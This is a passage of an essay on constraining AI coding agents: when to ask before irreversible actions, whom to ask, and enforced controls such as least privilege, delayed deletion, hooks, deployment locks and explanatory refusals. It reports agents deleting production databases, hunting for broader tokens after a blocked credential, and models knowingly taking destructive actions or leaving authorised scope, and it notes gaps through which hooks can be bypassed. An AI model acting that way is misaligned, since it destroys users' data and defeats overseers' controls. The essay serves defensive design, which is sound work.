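When an error would be expensive, an agent doesn't need to suspect a particular gap before asking. With L at $200,000, q at 90% and c at $8, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of any error exceeds 1 in 22,500. No agent should be that sure it is right about a database it first saw ten minutes ago. Even at a q of 5%, the threshold is 1 in 1,250. A company can therefore require agents to ask before any irreversible deletion, however confident they are. Agents don't seem to reason this way by themselves, since those in Ji and colleagues' benchmark asked when a target was unclear but hardly ever because an action was dangerous.

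The agent should ask an open question. An engineer asked "May I delete this database?" may just say yes, while "Does anything use this database that wouldn't appear in last month's logins?" might remind them of the accountant who opens it every January.

This does not help with small norms. Tagging a vice president in a bug report does little harm each time, so no sensible rule would require the agent to ask first, and it will keep doing it until somebody objects. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that, in their mathematical setting, an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk a catastrophe. A new employee asks fewer questions as she learns the organization, but an agent that starts every session without that experience has less reason to stop asking.

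### Whom to ask

The person who assigned the task is the right one to ask what she wants, but other people often know more about the systems involved. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user could have said which job was hers, but if the agent had picked a colleague's job, only the colleague would have known what depended on it.

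At the invented company, the manager can tell the agent that she wants a lower storage bill. The database engineer knows what is on the server, and whoever wrote the invoicing job knows that it still reads the tax tables. Only the head of operations can allow a change during a freeze. An agent can reach these people if its context file lists a contact for each system, as the two entries on freezes and the production database did, and if the harness lets it message them.

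Sometimes the person an agent asks has to ask somebody else. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a user wants to buy some things for his brother, but the money the brother sent doesn't match the total price. The user checks with his brother and reports that he forgot to mention one item. The simulated user has this answer immediately, but a real brother might reply the next morning, and an agent that can't put the task aside and resume it may guess instead.

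A person who doesn't know may not say so. The simulated users in both benchmarks tell the agent to decide for itself when it asks something outside their script, and busy managers do the same. An agent can easily mistake "use your judgment" for permission, even though the manager has told it nothing about the database. A confident yes may be no more informative. Grigorev approved the command that destroyed his course platform because he shared the agent's false belief about the file, so q was close to zero. The agent would have done better to show him that the file listed his live database and ask whether he expected that.

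"I don't know" is more useful than either reply. If neither the manager nor the database engineer can say what uses the old database, the agent should raise its estimate of p and look for a third person. If nobody is available, it should choose a step that reduces L. Claude Code's auto mode ends an unattended run after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

The agent with the old database could instead start by switching off access, as the experienced colleague would, and tell the engineer on call how to switch it back on. The company would then send its invoices a few hours late.

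## Enforcing rules in the infrastructure or telling the agent about them

The engineer on call can protect the old database only if the agent asks before deleting it. The company could instead give the agent an account that can't delete anything, or set up the server so that a deletion takes a month to become final. These are enforced constraints, which the system applies whatever the agent knows or intends. A rule in a prompt or context file is advisory, because it works only if the model follows it.

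Operations teams developed most enforced constraints to protect systems from people and faulty scripts, and they work on agents in much the same way.

### Separate credentials and least privilege

The simplest constraint is to give each environment its own accounts and give the agent credentials only for the test copy. If the agent connects to a live server by mistake, the login fails and the data is unaffected.

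Least privilege applies the same idea within one environment. Every account gets only the permissions its task requires, so an agent that reports on storage costs can read the size of each table but can't delete any tables. Somebody has to work out what the task requires, and the system has to offer permissions narrow enough to match. Railway, for example, had no token limited to changing web domains.

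Replit separated its development and production environments after its agent deleted Lemkin's data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a beta version in which apps use a development database by default. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. Programs find their database through a setting named DATABASE_URL, which holds the address of the development database in the agent's sessions and of the production database in the published app. The agent can therefore write and test code without knowing which database is in production. It can view production data only through a read-only replica.

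The agent can still affect production indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database, such as deleted columns, to the live database. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy of production, and waits for approval. A user who approves without checking can still lose live data. For example, if the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in the old column.

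The separation also took a while to reach every app. Under Replit's older system, copying an app copied its database address, so both apps used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost a year after the SaaStr deletion. Its documentation also warns that the command line in a workspace may show a setting that reads "production" even though the workspace uses the development database. The setting describes Replit's own platform.

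Lemkin had also complained that the agent ignored his freeze. According to The Stack, Masad responded by promising a planning and chat mode in which the agent could not change the code. SaaStr credited Replit with fixing many of the problems in a release a few days later, but still questioned whether people without a developer should build commercial apps this way.

### Deletion protection, delay and backups

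Deletion protection is a setting on a database or disk that makes the provider refuse to delete it until somebody switches the setting off. An agent whose account can change the setting may switch it off to complete its task, so permission to change it should belong to a different account.

With delayed deletion, the data disappears from use immediately, but the provider destroys it later. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the process for deletions in Railway's dashboard:

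1. The server checks that the user may make the change. For a destructive change, the user has to be an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, has to pass that check as well.
2. The system marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits until somebody cancels or the time runs out.
5. After a cancellation it restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the disk and cleans up the records.

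If an error interrupts this process, the system clears the mark and reports the failure, so a fault normally leaves the data in place. But another part of the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay, or if the information about the user or the batch of changes is missing.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway has extended the 48 hours to API requests like the PocketOS agent's and now delays the deletion of both the volume and its backups. He also recommends a newer way for agents to connect. The user logs in through the browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and no token is left on the disk. The agent has a fixed set of tools, so Abdelwahab concludes that it can't "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, but the PocketOS agent would not have found this kind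 of access in an unrelated file.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Invoicing runs every night, so the invented company would discover a Thursday deletion on Friday morning. But if the agent deleted the database at six on Friday evening, the 48-hour delay would end on Sunday evening, before anybody was back at work. The archive that the accountant opens every January would need a delay of up to a year. Delaying the deletion of a volume also doesn't protect the data if an agent empties the tables inside it.

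Backups cover that case if the agent can't reach them, as with Railway's own offsite copies at PocketOS. Ideally, they are stored under a separate account, and the agent's credentials let it add new copies but not delete old ones. Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring a production database to a chosen time, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

### Blocking a command in the harness

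A harness can also stop a command before it runs. In Claude Code, a company can write a *hook*, a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as before each tool call. The harness passes the script the tool's name and arguments, including the full text of any shell command. The script returns exit code 2 to block the call and 0 otherwise. If the script blocks the call, the harness adds the script's explanation to the model's context window.

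Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md files and the agent's own notes as "context, not enforced configuration", whereas permissions and hooks apply "whether Claude follows them or not". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises against relying on a context file to prevent anything that must never happen. The model follows such a rule most of the time, but it can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, under pressure, or when a file contains text written to mislead it, even though Anthropic's harness tells it to follow the context file exactly.

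Hooks have gaps of their own, which Anthropic documents:

- If the script crashes, it usually returns some other exit code, and the harness lets the command run. A company can change this so that a failure blocks the action.
- A hook that watches the file-editing tools does not notice a shell command that rewrites the same file.
- The filter that selects which shell commands a hook examines is only approximate, so Anthropic recommends permission rules for an absolute ban.
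- A project's settings file can switch hooks off. Hooks that an administrator installs centrally keep running unless the administrator disables them too.

A hook also catches only the actions its author anticipated. One that blocks *rm -rf*, the usual command for deleting a folder and everything in it, would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because that was a web request.

Ji and colleagues propose another check below the harness, in the operating system, which could intercept the calls behind a destructive operation and block them or require outside confirmation. This would catch a file deletion however the agent phrased it. It is less suited to cloud services, where deleting a volume and listing volumes are both network requests, and the check can't tell them apart unless it can read their contents.

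### One freeze as a sentence and as a lock

Suppose the manager asks the agent on Friday to archive the tables in the old database, but the audit freeze lasts until Monday at nine. The company could write in the prompt: "Do not change anything on a live server before Monday at 9:00." Or it could build a deployment lock, so that every change to a live server has to go through one release system, which checks the freeze calendar and refuses changes during a freeze.

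| The agent's state | With the sentence | With the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant: a summary of the session left out the sentence | It archives the tables and sees a success message | The release system refuses, and the agent learns about the freeze from the error |
| Mistaken: it believes that the server named "staging" isn't live | It archives the tables and believes it has obeyed | The release system refuses if its list of live servers includes this one |
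| Overconfident: it decides that archiving is harmless and doesn't count as a change | It archives the tables and perhaps mentions this afterwards | The release system refuses, and the agent may look for another way |

The lock handles ignorance best, since it works whatever the agent knows. In the second row, it works only if somebody on the operations team knew that the server held live data. If whoever compiled the list relied on server names, they made the same mistake as the agent, and the lock lets the change through.

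The lock in the third row works only if the release system is the only way to access production. An agent with the database password could connect directly and archive the tables, and an agent that finds a token with broad permissions could do more damage. Teams that use such locks therefore usually give production credentials only to the release system.

The lock can also block more than it needs to. An agent that is told about the freeze can still read the tables and prepare the archive for Monday, but an engineer in a hurry might enforce the freeze by cutting off all access to the server, which would prevent both.

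### How well current models keep to stated limits

Companies would need to enforce fewer rules in their infrastructure if models reliably followed the rules they were told. Developers report some evidence on this in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's safety tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless or destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. It also refused fewer legitimate requests, so the improvement didn't come from a general reluctance to act.

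However, Anthropic writes in the card covering Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal computations suggest that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. If that is right, these are cases of disregarded rules, and repeating the rule would probably do little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no *new* concerning properties, but that does not show how often the old ones appear.

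OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. These actions include losing data, gaining excessive access and getting around controls. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. The overview doesn't give the underlying rates, so an operations team can learn little about its own risk from this comparison. Both developers were also assessing their own products.

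In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits and still have it push through obstacles. An agent in the middle of a task can see a refused command as another obstacle to push through.

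A small failure rate matters when many agents are at work. Suppose a written freeze should stop agents 200 times, and they obey it 99% of the time. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one forbidden change gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 99.9% obedience it is still about 18%. A lock would stop all 200 changes unless it had a gap, in which case it could let through every change that took the unguarded route.

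### What a lock cannot supply

A lock exists only because somebody knew the rule and encoded it. The operations team can lock the release system during the audit because the head of operations declared the freeze. Nobody would have locked the old database to protect invoicing, since the people who set up locks had forgotten that invoicing used it. Context files have the same difficulty, but a mistake in a lock is harder to see, as Crane's token showed.

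Some constraints need much less local knowledge. Delayed deletion and separate backups protect every database, including the ones whose importance everybody has forgotten. Invoicing would still fail on the first night without its tables, but an engineer could restore them the next day. Delayed deletion and backups are good defaults when the facts an agent needs are ones nobody thinks to write down.

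A company may also believe it has a protection that it lacks. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions for everyone else in a workspace. The two policies that Abdelwahab lists restrict public web addresses and public network connections, so turning them on would not prevent deletions. The surest way to test a protection is to try the forbidden action on a target where it would do no harm.

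Locks also block legitimate work. Suppose the disk on the live server fills up on Saturday, during the freeze, and customers can't place orders. The repair takes two minutes, but the release system blocks it. Operations teams prepare for this with an emergency override, often called *break-glass* access. An authorized person can use it immediately, and the system records the use, alerts colleagues and withdraws the access after an hour or so. The agent can prepare the repair and explain why it is urgent, but only a person should be able to use the override, because an overconfident agent would declare emergencies too readily. The drawback is that customers have to wait if no authorized person is available. Staff who are blocked too often tend to ask for permanent administrator accounts, and the agents they run may inherit that access.

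Finally, infrastructure can't enforce many norms, such as leaving a lively argument alone. The mail server could hold all messages to one client on Fridays, but it would also hold the urgent reply the client had asked for, and the calendar invitation would still go out. Access controls can keep an agent out of the leaders' channel, as Team Agent's users did by moving their conversations, but an agent that has to read the channel also has to judge what it may repeat elsewhere.

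Claude Code offers an intermediate option, a hook that sends the proposed action to a second model with a question such as "Does this message reveal anything from the leaders' channel?" The check runs every time without relying on the agent to start it, but the answer depends on a model's judgment. The second model also has only the information in the question and the hook's data, so it will approve the email if neither mentions the rule about Fridays.

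### Refusals that explain the rule

Ji and colleagues consider training, the harness and the operating system as places to prevent overstepping, and conclude that none is sufficient alone. Telling the agent about the freeze and enforcing it with a lock are also each insufficient alone. An agent that knows about the freeze from the start can spend Friday checking the tables and write a script for Monday, while an agent that only runs into the lock may work for two hours before it learns that the last step is impossible. The lock is still needed to stop an agent that has lost the instruction or decided that it doesn't apply.

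A refusal is also a chance to supply the missing fact. Compare two messages that the release system could return on Friday:

- "Permission denied."
- "Refused: changes to live servers are frozen until Monday 9:00 because of the audit. Your credentials are working. You may read data and prepare changes. Do not use another route. For an outage, contact the head of operations."

The first message looks the same as a password failure, so an agent trying to finish its task has good reason to look for another password. The PocketOS agent began searching for a token after a credential problem, although a rule didn't cause that problem. The second message makes clear that the block is a rule, describes the work that is still allowed, and identifies the person who can make an exception. It can't force the agent to comply, so other ways around the rule still need to be blocked.

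In Claude Code, the text a blocking hook returns goes to the model as feedback so that, according to Anthropic, the model can adjust its approach. A hook can also ask the user to approve a doubtful command instead of refusing it. Anthropic describes the mechanism but does not measure how often an explanation stops an agent from trying a workaround. Explaining a rule when it blocks an action is consistent with what Dagenais and colleagues found among newcomers at IBM, who tended not to absorb explanations given before they needed them. The agent receives the error message just after it tries a forbidden action, so nobody has to predict which session will need the explanation.

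People need the explanation as well. In May 2026, the Railway customer danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the company's agent had erased his data and created an empty volume. Railway holds its agent's destructive changes for review before applying them. An automated reply from Railway, based on his screenshots, said both changes were marked "Discarded", so neither had taken effect. If the reply was right, the constraint had worked, but the customer still believed he had lost his data. He would have known otherwise if the agent had told him that it had only proposed the deletion.

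When a release system rejects a release during a freeze, its message can go out of date like any other written context, so the system should take the freeze's end time from the calendar it already checks. Extending the freeze in the calendar then also updates the message.
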